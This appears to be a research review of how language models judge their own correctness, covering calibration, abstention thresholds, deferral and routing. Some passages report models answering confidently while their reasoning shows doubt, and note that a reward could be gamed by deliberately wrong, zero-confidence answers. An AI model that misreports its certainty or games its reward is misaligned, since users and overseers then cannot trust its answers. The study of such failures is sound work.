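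They wrote 2,925 questions, each giving a description that fits two scientists and a fact that rules out one of them. For example, a question might describe a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether the physicist is Einstein or Fermi. Two separate questions checked whether the model knew the relevant fact about each person. The models could not search the web.

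The table shows how often models chose the wrong scientist even though they had answered both separate questions correctly. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give the AUROC of a hypothetical monitor that uses only perfect information about whether the model has both facts to predict whether the model will choose the right scientist.

| Model | Errors with both facts known, low effort | Errors with both facts known, high effort | AUROC of perfect fact monitor, low effort | AUROC of perfect fact monitor, high effort |
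|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 2.6% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 6.0% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% | 6.3% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Even knowing exactly which facts a model has would be a weak guide to whether it answers these questions correctly. At low reasoning effort, 61 percent of Claude's errors were on questions for which it knew both facts. More effort removed most such errors in Claude and DeepSeek, so giving those models a larger reasoning budget would be better than having them decline. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini. But comparisons between Gemini and the others are unreliable because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions.

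All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association between a person and a particular award, institution or field leads the model to overlook the decisive fact. This remains a hypothesis because they did not examine the models' internal activity or training data.

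Models made similar mistakes even when the question contained everything they needed. In one problem from a set of 500 everyday problems, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. One model recommended walking. This resembles the water-lily problem, where people also give an answer that comes to mind easily but ignores a condition. Error rates across the set ranged from 3.6 percent for Gemini to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek.

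These results support half of the earlier prediction about known facts. Models do fail when they know every fact, but Hu and colleagues did not measure question-time confidence, so we don't know whether it was too high. To find out, a developer could select questions for which the model has shown it knows every fact, then calculate the AUROC of the confidence signal on those questions alone.

Standard signals did poorly on a similar test, even with the model's answers available. On questions where Llama 3.1 8B knew both facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52, and the best method based on the model's internal activity scored 0.73. A checker that could compare the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.93. This suggests that looking up the facts again can help even when the model already knows them.

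### Problems that cannot be solved

Some problems leave out information that the solver needs. Unlike an error made partway through the solution, this defect is present when the model reads the question, so the model's confidence at that point could in principle reflect it. If models still try to solve these problems, the reason can't be that later steps are unpredictable.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) created unanswerable problems by deleting the text before the final question in standard mathematics and science tests. One GSM8K problem says that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Without that sentence, the problem is only "How many clips did Natalia sell altogether in April and May?" A model that answers 72 has either remembered the original problem or invented the missing numbers.

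Researchers measured how often models abstained on unanswerable questions, counting a request for the missing information as abstention. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Training for reasoning lowered abstention by an average of 24 percent, and abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where developers train such models most heavily.

Allowing more reasoning did not reliably make models abstain from unanswerable problems. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With longer limits, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. If a model's confidence is low because the problem lacks necessary information, a developer who gives it more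 reasoning tokens may therefore get more invented answers.

The likely cause is the reward used in training. If every training problem has an answer and only correct answers earn a reward, a model never benefits from pointing out that a problem is incomplete. Results from one series of models fit this explanation. Abstention generally improved during earlier training stages, then fell after a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. However, abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

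The models often seemed to notice the problem. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is a failure of control more than of monitoring, much like that of the models that rated a problem as doubtful but did not spend more time on it.

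Both studies date from 2025, and the reasoning comparison in *AbstentionBench* covers only two pairs of models, so the size of the effect may not hold for current models. The scoring was also imperfect, since the model that judged whether a response was an abstention agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when a model should not give a definite answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with no large rise in unnecessary abstentions. A developer could also check the written reasoning for signs of doubt, but this flags more answerable problems too. The increase was greatest for models such as s1.1. Its developers encourage it to write "Wait" and reconsider, so it expresses doubt even about problems it can solve.

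## Judging a reasoned answer after it is produced

After working through the word problem, a model can reread its steps to judge its answer. Rereading could make that judgment more accurate or only make the model more confident. The model might find a mistake it made at step six, or it might become more confident in a wrong total because the arithmetic looks neat.

### Confidence before and after an attempt

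*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared the ratings that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave before and after answering. Each model first estimated its chance of success without attempting the question. It then answered with written reasoning, saw its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions from Stack Exchange, and 400 logic puzzles.

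| Model | Questions | Calibration error before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.48 → 0.29 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 → 0.47 | 0.77 → 0.70 |

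Claude's results in mathematics strongly support the prediction that, on reasoning tasks, confidence reported after answering is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC rose from chance to 0.79, far more than the margins of error of about 0.09. The other five changes in AUROC were smaller than 0.08, and their 95 percent intervals overlap. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 became much better calibrated but hardly any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, presumably because it lowered its confidence in both.

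The ratings the models made before answering do not show that recall is easier to judge than reasoning. GPT-5.4 ranked questions better in mathematics and logic than in trivia, and Claude ranked them best in logic. But the reasoning problems varied in difficulty, so the ratings may only reflect how hard each problem looked.

Kale also limited each response to 450 tokens, which is short for a hard mathematics problem. If a solution stopped before reaching an answer, a model could tell that the attempt had failed without finding any mistake in the reasoning. Some of the improvement in mathematics may come from these cases.

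In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters made the same two ratings on nine datasets. Kale also trained probes on the models' activity at each stage. The table gives the average AUROC across the five models.

| Questions | Stated confidence before → after | Probe before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.76 |
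| Logic | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.63 → 0.67 |

Stated confidence improved slightly after answering for every model in every domain, with the smallest gain in mathematics. The large benefit in mathematics therefore comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The probes did better than stated confidence at both stages, so the models' activity contained information about correctness that their ratings did not reflect.

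The two studies are not independent evidence about GPT-5.4 and Claude, because their AUROCs for these models match after rounding even though the studies list different datasets. In both, Claude's calibration error on logic puzzles was 0.34 before answering, but afterward it rose to 0.47 in one study and fell to 0.27 in the other. The drop in Claude's AUROC on logic appears in both.

### Predicting the later judgment

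Kale estimates that post-answer confidence takes 2.3 to 2.5 times the computation of a rating based on the question alone. To avoid this cost, he trained a predictor that reads only the question-time activity but imitates the post-answer probe. The training has two steps:

1. A probe learns to predict correctness from the model's activity after it has answered.
2. A second predictor learns to reproduce that probe's scores from the activity before the model answers.

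The second predictor reached an AUROC of 0.73 on factual questions, 0.70 on logic and 0.65 on mathematics. In all three areas, it scored higher than an ordinary question-time probe but lower than the post-answer probe. It likely improved on the question-time probe because the post-answer probe's scores are less noisy than right-or-wrong labels. If a model has a 60 percent chance of solving a problem, a single attempt gives a label of 0 or 1, while the post-answer probe might give a score closer to 0.6.

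Better training data for the earlier judgment can therefore provide much of the apparent advantage of judging later. The predictor also worked on new datasets in the same domain. But when Kale trained it in one domain and tested it in another, such as training on factual recall and testing on mathematics, it gave no consistent improvement over an ordinary probe. A developer would need to train it on examples of the kind of reasoning it will judge.

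### Which mistakes stay confident

Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers from Kale's first experiment into gaps in knowledge, invented knowledge and faulty reasoning. Answers with invented knowledge had the highest average confidence, at 84 percent before answering and 76 percent after. Answers with faulty reasoning had the lowest. But the annotators counted knowledge as invented only if the model stated it confidently, and they treated explicit hedging as a sign of a gap in knowledge. The difference in confidence is therefore partly a result of how they defined the categories.

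Confidence in these wrong answers generally fell after the attempt, which counts against the idea that writing out an answer always makes a model more certain. The size of the drop did not distinguish the three kinds of error.

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* varied models' competence in several ways, including partly degrading their memory, cutting their reasoning short, using smaller models, and supplying evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence. They were much more overconfident when their memory was partial or outdated than when they had no relevant knowledge or reasoned from supplied evidence.

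This fits Koriat's accessibility account, since a partial memory brings something to mind and complete ignorance does not. It also suggests that a derivation can go wrong without looking wrong, because a model that half remembers a formula can get it wrong and then apply it correctly at every later step. However, we can't infer from the result about memory whether cutting reasoning short has a similar effect on confidence.

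### Growing certainty

Fu and colleagues tested how a model's judgment changes as its reasoning accumulates. They had Qwen2.5 7B write solutions to problems from MATH, then showed it longer and longer portions of each solution. At each point they asked, "Can you solve this problem correctly?" and calculated

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P is the probability the model gave to each word. A value of 0.5 means the model is undecided, and values near 0 or 1 mean it is nearly certain.

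As the model saw more of its solution, J moved towards 1 when the model's final judgment was yes and towards 0 when it was no. The AUROC that Fu and colleagues report also rose, but it measures how well J predicts that final judgment, not how well J predicts whether the model solved the problem. If the final judgment is whichever of yes or no is more probable, this AUROC must reach 1 by the end, however inaccurate the judgments are.

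For example, suppose a model's final judgment is yes for 80 of 100 problems and no for the other 20, and half of its answers in each group are correct. Its final J predicts that judgment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the judgment itself has an AUROC of only 0.5 for predicting whether the answers are correct.

The experiment therefore shows growing certainty but provides no evidence about accuracy. The rising warmth ratings showed that people can also become more certain as they approach a wrong answer. To find out whether the reasoning helped, a developer could repeat the procedure and compare J at each point with whether the finished solution was correct.

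### Better calibration, weaker discrimination

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models' stated confidence became more accurate as their reasoning unfolded, while ordinary models showed no such trend. Removing parts of the reasoning showed that exploring alternatives and backtracking were important to the improvement. Ordinary models also gave more accurate confidence when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

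These habits could plausibly help because they can expose errors. If a model solves the word problem by a second method and gets a different total, it has evidence that at least one attempt is wrong, which it would not get from following a single line of reasoning.

In contrast, *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in five experiments. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper found that long reasoning improved performance but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model was best at telling them apart.

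This may be partly because the first finding concerns calibration and the second concerns discrimination. In the following invented example, a model answers 100 problems with and without written reasoning.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 0.95 on 40 right and 10 wrong | 0.85 on 50 right and 10 wrong |
| Lower confidence | 0.85 on 10 right and 40 wrong | 0.75 on 30 right and 10 wrong |
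| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Reasoning almost removes the calibration error here, mostly because accuracy rises to match the model's high confidence. But the model becomes much worse at identifying its remaining errors. Those errors may also be harder to detect, because reasoning has already removed the obvious ones.

The studies also differ in that one followed confidence within a single piece of reasoning, while the other compared models that reason to different extents. Liu and colleagues point out that Sha and colleagues used only digit-manipulation tasks, so that result may not extend to other reasoning. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure both calibration and AUROC on the same problems, with and without long reasoning.

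A comparison of 20 models fits the idea that a more accurate model is not always better at judging its own answers. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) found that the most accurate model, GLM-5, ranked ninth at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth in accuracy but second in self-judgment. The models differed in many ways besides how much they reasoned, so the comparison does not show that reasoning caused these differences in ranking.

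Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 judged their completed answers well but failed to use that ability. When they had other options, such as asking for a hint, they still answered directly 98.6 percent of the time.

### What the working reveals

A developer can also ignore the model's rating and look for signs of error in the written reasoning, such as its length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small reasoning models attempt each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

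This compares attempts at the same problem, so difficulty cannot explain the difference in average length between right and wrong attempts. But a few very long attempts can produce that gap, so it doesn't show how often the shorter of two attempts is right. The gap may also differ for models trained to write less.

Another sign is how certain the model is about each token. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, collected 128 solutions to each of 3,600 questions, 1,200 from each of three benchmarks. At each token they calculated

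c = −(1/20) Σ log P(j),

where P(1) to P(20) are the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. If the model strongly favours one token, the other 19 have very small probabilities and c is high. If it spreads its probability among many tokens, c is lower.

They trained a small neural network to predict whether a solution was correct from these values alone, without the question or the words of the solution. The network separated right solutions from wrong ones better than a simple average of the last values. The values near the end were the most informative, as we would expect if much of the evidence appears only as the model completes its answer. However, the test compared solutions to different questions, so the network may have partly learned to recognise easy questions.

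The signal was also weaker on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions with tempting wrong options. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's values predicted correctness there only a little better than chance, although a 7-billion-parameter model's values predicted it much better. A small model's writing may be just as confident when it leads to a tempting wrong option as when it leads to the right one.

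### Mathematics and medicine

The usefulness of such signs depends on the subject. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict correctness from surface features of the language in models' reasoning. They tested three models on mathematics word problems (MathQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and elementary science questions (OpenBookQA), with 500 test questions of each kind. The table gives AUROCs for the models before any further training.

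| Model | Mathematics | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

For all three models, the reasoning was a much better guide to whether an answer was correct in mathematics than in medicine. When a model gets stuck in a calculation, its writing may change in visible ways. But if it misremembers which drug treats a disease, it can write the same sentence it would have written otherwise, with only the drug's name changed. Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest that answers in medicine and science depend more on knowledge that isn't visible in the surface features of the text.

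Before a model answers, recall was expected to be easier to judge than reasoning. Afterwards, reasoning may be easier to judge, because a calculation error may leave traces in the working while a missing fact may leave none. A medical question that requires both could therefore need one signal for the facts and another for the inference.

The way developers train medical models may add to the difficulty. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined models trained on medical reasoning written by other models. Their answers improved, but their written reasoning got worse, and it was substantially noisier even when the answer was correct. If mistakes in the reasoning often don't affect the answer, finding one is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.

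The wording of an explanation can also indicate whether the answer is right. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers were doing in classroom transcripts and briefly explain each label. Explanations of wrong labels were five times more likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could", while explanations of correct labels contained more words such as "because" and "therefore". For most kinds of label, those with shorter explanations were also more often correct.

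The explanations were short justifications given with a label, so the result may not apply to long derivations. The researchers split the 30,300 explanations into training and test sets at random. If explanations of the same classroom remark appeared in both sets, the classifier could have learned which remarks were hard to label. Hedging is also weak evidence of an error in a model like s1.1, whose training encourages it to reconsider even when it is right.

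### A convincing explanation for a wrong answer

Another approach is to have a second model check whether the reasoning supports the answer. Xiong and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as a judge and gave it background information but not the correct answers. It scored from 0 to 100 how well each explanation supported the chosen answer.

The judge gave Ministral's explanations of its medical answers an average score of 94.9, but only 65 percent of the answers were correct. Even if every explanation of a correct answer had scored 100, the explanations of wrong answers would have had to average at least 85, so the judge rated many of them as convincing.

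This polished error fits the fluency prediction, although here a second model judged the answer rather than the model rating its own confidence. A judge that checks only whether an explanation is coherent can miss a false fact that the whole explanation depends on. A developer should compare the scores such a judge gives to right and wrong answers before using it to decide which answers to release.

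### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of repairing confidence afterwards, a developer can train a model to report it accurately. In a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, the model reasons, gives an answer and states its confidence q. Let A be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model's reward is

R = A − (q − A)².

A correct answer with a confidence of 1 earns 1 point, and a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 1 point. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

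p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. For example, if p is 0.6, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 points on average, while a confidence of 1 earns 0.20. An ordinary reward for correct answers would average 0.6 in both cases, so it would give the model no incentive to report uncertainty.

The first term in the reward is also necessary, because a model that received only −(q − A)² could get the best possible score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. With the full reward, the model does better by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and accurately reporting the probability that it is correct.

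RLCR also rewards discrimination, but only when the model has useful cues to base it on. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half the problems and a 30 percent chance on the rest. Reporting those chances earns an average of 0.45 points, while reporting 60 percent every time earns 0.36. If the model cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart, 60 percent is the best report it can give. The reward therefore favors learning useful cues, but training might still teach the model cues that work only on familiar problems.

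RLCR's developers reported in 2025 that it improved calibration on both familiar and new kinds of question. That is encouraging, but a general drop in confidence could also improve calibration on a new dataset. To test whether self-judgment transfers, developers would also need to measure AUROC on the new questions, separately for each task.

CoRA adds the quality of the explanation to the reward. If C is the probability the model gives to its chosen option and Q is the judge's score for the explanation, both between 0 and 1, the reward is

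R = A(1 + λT) − γ(1 − A)C − β max(C − Q, 0).

T is higher when confidence and explanation quality are both high and close together. The second term penalises confident wrong answers. The third penalises confidence that exceeds explanation quality, whether or not the answer is right. λ, γ and β set the weight of each part.

Xiong and colleagues compared CoRA with training that rewarded only correct answers. In mathematics, all three models had a lower calibration error with CoRA. Gemma's, for example, was 0.26 with CoRA and 0.30 with the simpler reward. In medicine, the simpler reward did better for two of the three models, and calibration error was at least 0.30 for every model after either kind of training.

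CoRA also made Gemma's medical explanations much more convincing but its answers only slightly more accurate. The judge's average score rose from 81 to 94, while accuracy rose from 52 to 56 percent. After training, a reader who trusted good explanations would therefore have more reason to believe Gemma's wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues trained each model on 200 examples and tested it on the same kind of question, so their results do not show whether CoRA's benefits transfer to other subjects.

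### When every attempt makes the same mistake

A developer who cannot trust a single piece of reasoning can have the model solve the problem several times and compare the answers. This works well when errors are independent. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and makes mistakes at different steps when it fails. With nine attempts, at least five will be correct about 90 percent of the time. Wrong attempts will usually end in different answers, so low agreement is a useful warning of error.

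Suppose another model always solves the same 70 percent of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. Its accuracy on a single attempt is also 70 percent, but nine attempts are no better than one. All nine agree on every problem, so answer consistency has an AUROC of 0.5. The developer cannot distinguish the two models by their accuracy on single attempts.

Attempts are likely to share an error when it comes from something they have in common. If a model misreads "three more than" as "three times", every attempt may solve the wrong equation correctly. Attempts can also share an error if the model relies on a false fact or ignores a changed condition in a familiar puzzle. On multiple-choice questions, even independent mistakes sometimes match by chance because there are only a few wrong options.

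Liu, Liu and Ran's results show how many errors can remain after repeated attempts. They took the most common of 128 answers to each of 300 test questions per benchmark. They then tried giving more weight to solutions that their network rated as likely to be correct.

| Questions | Wrong after a majority vote | Wrong after a weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20 | About 18 |
| MATH | 16 | About 15 |
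| MMLU science and mathematics | 55 | About 53 |

The model probably favoured a wrong answer on most of these questions, because 128 attempts would usually have been enough to identify the correct answer if it had been the model's most likely one. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. Weighting the votes corrected only one or two questions per benchmark. A weighted vote can select a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached, but not one that no attempt reached.

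On MMLU, accuracy fell from 82 to 75 percent when the vote included only the tenth of solutions with the highest token confidence near the end. Liu, Liu and Ran attribute the drop to having too few votes left, but confident solutions that shared a mistake would also lower accuracy.

Taking more samples from the same model gives a more precise estimate of which answer it favours, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be true. To expose an error the samples share, a developer has to change what they have in common, for example by having a program do the calculation, looking up the facts, or asking a different model. A different model may not help, because the pairs that Ashuach and colleagues studied were both right or both wrong on about three-quarters of mathematics questions. The useful measure is how often two checkers give the same wrong answer, because comparing their answers cannot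 reveal those errors.

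## Setting and checking an abstention or deferral rule

A developer who has a confidence signal still has to decide how much confidence an answer needs before the system releases it. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and declining or deferring earns 0. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns an average of

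p − c(1 − p)

points, which is positive when

p > c / (1 + c).

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer (c = 1), the threshold is 50 percent. It rises to 75 percent when the penalty is three times the reward (c = 3) and 90 percent when it is nine times the reward (c = 9). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to a 1970 paper in which Chow weighed the penalty for errors against the penalty for refusing to classify an input.

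The threshold applies to each answer, not to the average of the answers released. Suppose c = 3, which sets the threshold at 75 percent, and a system releases 500 answers that are each 90 percent likely to be correct. If it also releases 300 answers that are each 70 percent likely to be correct, the average is still 82.5 percent, above the threshold. But the extra answers add about 210 correct and 90 wrong, a net loss of about 60 points (210 − 3 × 90).

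A developer can compare the signal with the threshold in a separate program or write the threshold into the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing it into the prompt when testing models. The prompt states the threshold t and warns that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is the same formula solved for the penalty.

Models trained on such prompts at first ignored the target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a training step that compares several attempts at one question and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. If half the attempts are correct and half are wrong, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9, so the model can't learn from the size of the penalty. They removed that step and adjusted the rewards to keep training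 stable. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19 to 49 percent. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent requested.

### Risk and coverage

A threshold determines the system's coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. If the confidence signal is useful, risk is low when the system answers only a few questions and rises as it gives less confident answers, whereas a useless signal produces a flat line at the overall error rate.

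The curve allows a fair comparison between systems that answer different numbers of questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5 percent of questions with 99 percent accuracy and another that answers 80 percent with 90 percent accuracy. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more correct answers, but these figures don't show which is better at choosing what to answer. The second model might also reach 99 percent accuracy if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about.

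Zhang and colleagues compared models at equal coverage to test whether training a model to abstain works better than applying a threshold from outside. TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain, had lower risk than thresholds applied to the original model. But the original model had answered about 84 percent of the questions TruthRL declined incorrectly, and a threshold on semantic entropy was equally good at picking out such questions. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. On factual questions, the only kind they tested, a developer may therefore lose little by keeping the threshold outside the model, where it is easy to change.

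A curve measured on one kind of question may not hold for another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-checking, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked its own answers, with average token probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, self-checking raised the share of questions the model could answer with at most 10 percent errors from 0.9 to 46.3 percent. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it lowered the error rate at 80 percent coverage only from 44 to 40 percent, and another score based on token probabilities did better.

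### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 factual and 1,000 reasoning questions, and it answers 60 percent of each set correctly. A wrong answer loses 3 points, so the threshold is 75 percent. The model's confidence signal is either high or low. It is high for 80 percent of the correct answers in each set, 20 percent of the wrong factual answers, and 65 percent of the wrong reasoning answers. The developer releases every answer with a high signal.

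| | Factual | Reasoning | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers released | 560 | 740 | 1,300 |
| Correct | 480 | 480 | 960 |
| Wrong | 80 | 260 | 340 |
| Risk | 14% | 35% | 26% |
| Score | +240 | −300 | −60 |

The rule works well on factual questions, but on reasoning questions it does worse than declining them all. Releasing only the factual answers would raise the total from −60 to +240. A developer who looked only at the pooled accuracy of the released answers (74 percent, just below the threshold) might conclude that the rule needed a small adjustment.

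The pooled figure also depends on what users ask. If 70 percent of the 2,000 questions were factual, 78 percent of the released answers would be correct and the score would be +156. The rule would then appear to pass, although it would still lose 180 points on reasoning questions.

If a better check on reasoning still marked 480 correct answers as high, the rule would break even with 160 wrong answers marked high. To do better than break even, the check would have to reduce the share of wrong answers marked high from 65 percent to below 40 percent.

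### Checking the rule before and after release

The developer should first sort questions by what they require, such as recalling a fact, calculating, or both. Sorting can help even without a confidence signal. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 294 questions of seven types to 14 models. The best single model failed 29 questions that another model got right in two separate runs. Assigning one fixed model to each type of question recovered 21 of them. But Lee chose the assignments using the same questions, so they might do less well on new ones.

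Each type then needs its own validation, with enough marked answers to support a conclusion. If 14 of 100 released answers are wrong, the 95 percent interval for the true risk is about 8 to 22 percent, which is below the 25 percent allowed at c = 3. If 7 of 50 are wrong, the observed error rate is the same, but the interval reaches 27 percent, which is above the limit.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a single threshold used without separate validation exceeded its risk limit in up to 47 percent of trials when they changed the mix of questions. Setting thresholds separately by topic and difficulty eliminated these violations for two of three models on ARC-Challenge, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the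 method sometimes declined every question.

An abstention rule may miss its accuracy target by more on factual questions than on reasoning questions. He et al. measured how far accuracy fell below the requested target, averaged over ten targets. Their 30-billion-parameter model had no shortfall on AIME mathematics but fell short by 37 percentage points on SimpleQA's factual questions. It answered only about 8 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly when required to answer them all, and the shortfall implies that its accuracy barely improved when it could decline. Its training included competition mathematics and HotpotQA, another factual set, where the shortfall was only 1 point. Similarity to the training questions may therefore have mattered more than whether a question required recall or reasoning.

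The next step is to read the wrong answers given with high confidence. A misread question, a false fact and an arithmetic slip may have the same confidence score but need different fixes. Once the system is running, these errors are easy to miss because reviewers see only the questions it defers. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, point out that a system that learns only from deferred questions can overestimate its accuracy at some confidence level, stop deferring at that level, and never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. Sending reviewers a random sample of the answers it didn't defer avoids this problem.

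After each model update, the developer should repeat the validation and refit any probe. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to answer more accurately often weakened its own confidence signals, while a probe refitted to the new model worked about as well as before. Small changes in the validation results may be noise. When Lee ran the same models on the same questions twice with identical settings, 5.4 percent of the scores changed. Running the old model twice shows how large a difference must be to be worth acting on.

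For reasoning, the developer should also move the main check to after the model has solved the problem. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routers that choose a model from the question alone. On five benchmarks, the best router was 11 to 29 percentage points less accurate than a perfect router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and further training improved accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Lucky guesses by individual models inflate the perfect router's accuracy, but on the benchmark where Lu and colleagues checked this, about 93 percent of the gap remained after accounting for these guesses. They suggest giving routers part of each model's attempt as well as the question. A check made before solving can still save computation if it beats a simple baseline, but *LLMRouterBench*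 (2026) found that several routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably do so.

### What deferral adds

Abstaining earns 0 points, but the value of deferring depends on the recipient. Let q be the recipient's chance of answering the question correctly and k the cost of asking, in points. Deferring earns q − c(1 − q) − k, so answering is better than deferring when

p > q − k / (1 + c),

and deferring is better than abstaining when

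q > (c + k) / (1 + c).

Suppose c = 3 and k = 0.4. If the recipient has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the model should answer when its own chance is above 80 percent and defer otherwise. If the recipient's chance is only 70 percent, deferring loses an average of 0.6 points, so the model should abstain when its own chance is below 75 percent.

q has to be measured on the questions the system defers. These are often hard for the recipient too, so its average accuracy can overstate q. In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with an 8-billion-parameter one on multiple-choice questions. The larger model corrected the smaller one on 12.4 percent of questions and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 5.3 percent. The smaller model failed 38.2 percent of the questions, so deferral could repair only about a third of its errors.

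Wang and colleagues therefore rank questions by the chance that the larger model will correct an error minus the chance that it will introduce one. This difference is the right quantity to rank by if every deferral costs the same, but their evidence for the size of the benefit is unreliable. They report that when the system deferred a quarter of the questions, 69 percent of deferrals corrected an error. That would be 17 percent of all questions, but a correction was possible on only 12.4 percent.

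How much computation deferral adds also depends on when the system decides to defer. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) distinguishes routers from cascades, which judge a cheaper model's answer before deciding whether to call a stronger one. A cascade's total computation includes every model it calls, as *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes. In Wang's experiment, the smaller model took 12.8 milliseconds per question and the larger one 19.6. At those speeds, the cascade is faster than using the larger model for everything only if it defers fewer than about 35 percent of questions.

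### Mistakes that two models share

If a second model checks the first one's answers, the errors that get through are those that both accept. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both accept as

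p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8 percent, so more than twice as many false claims get through.

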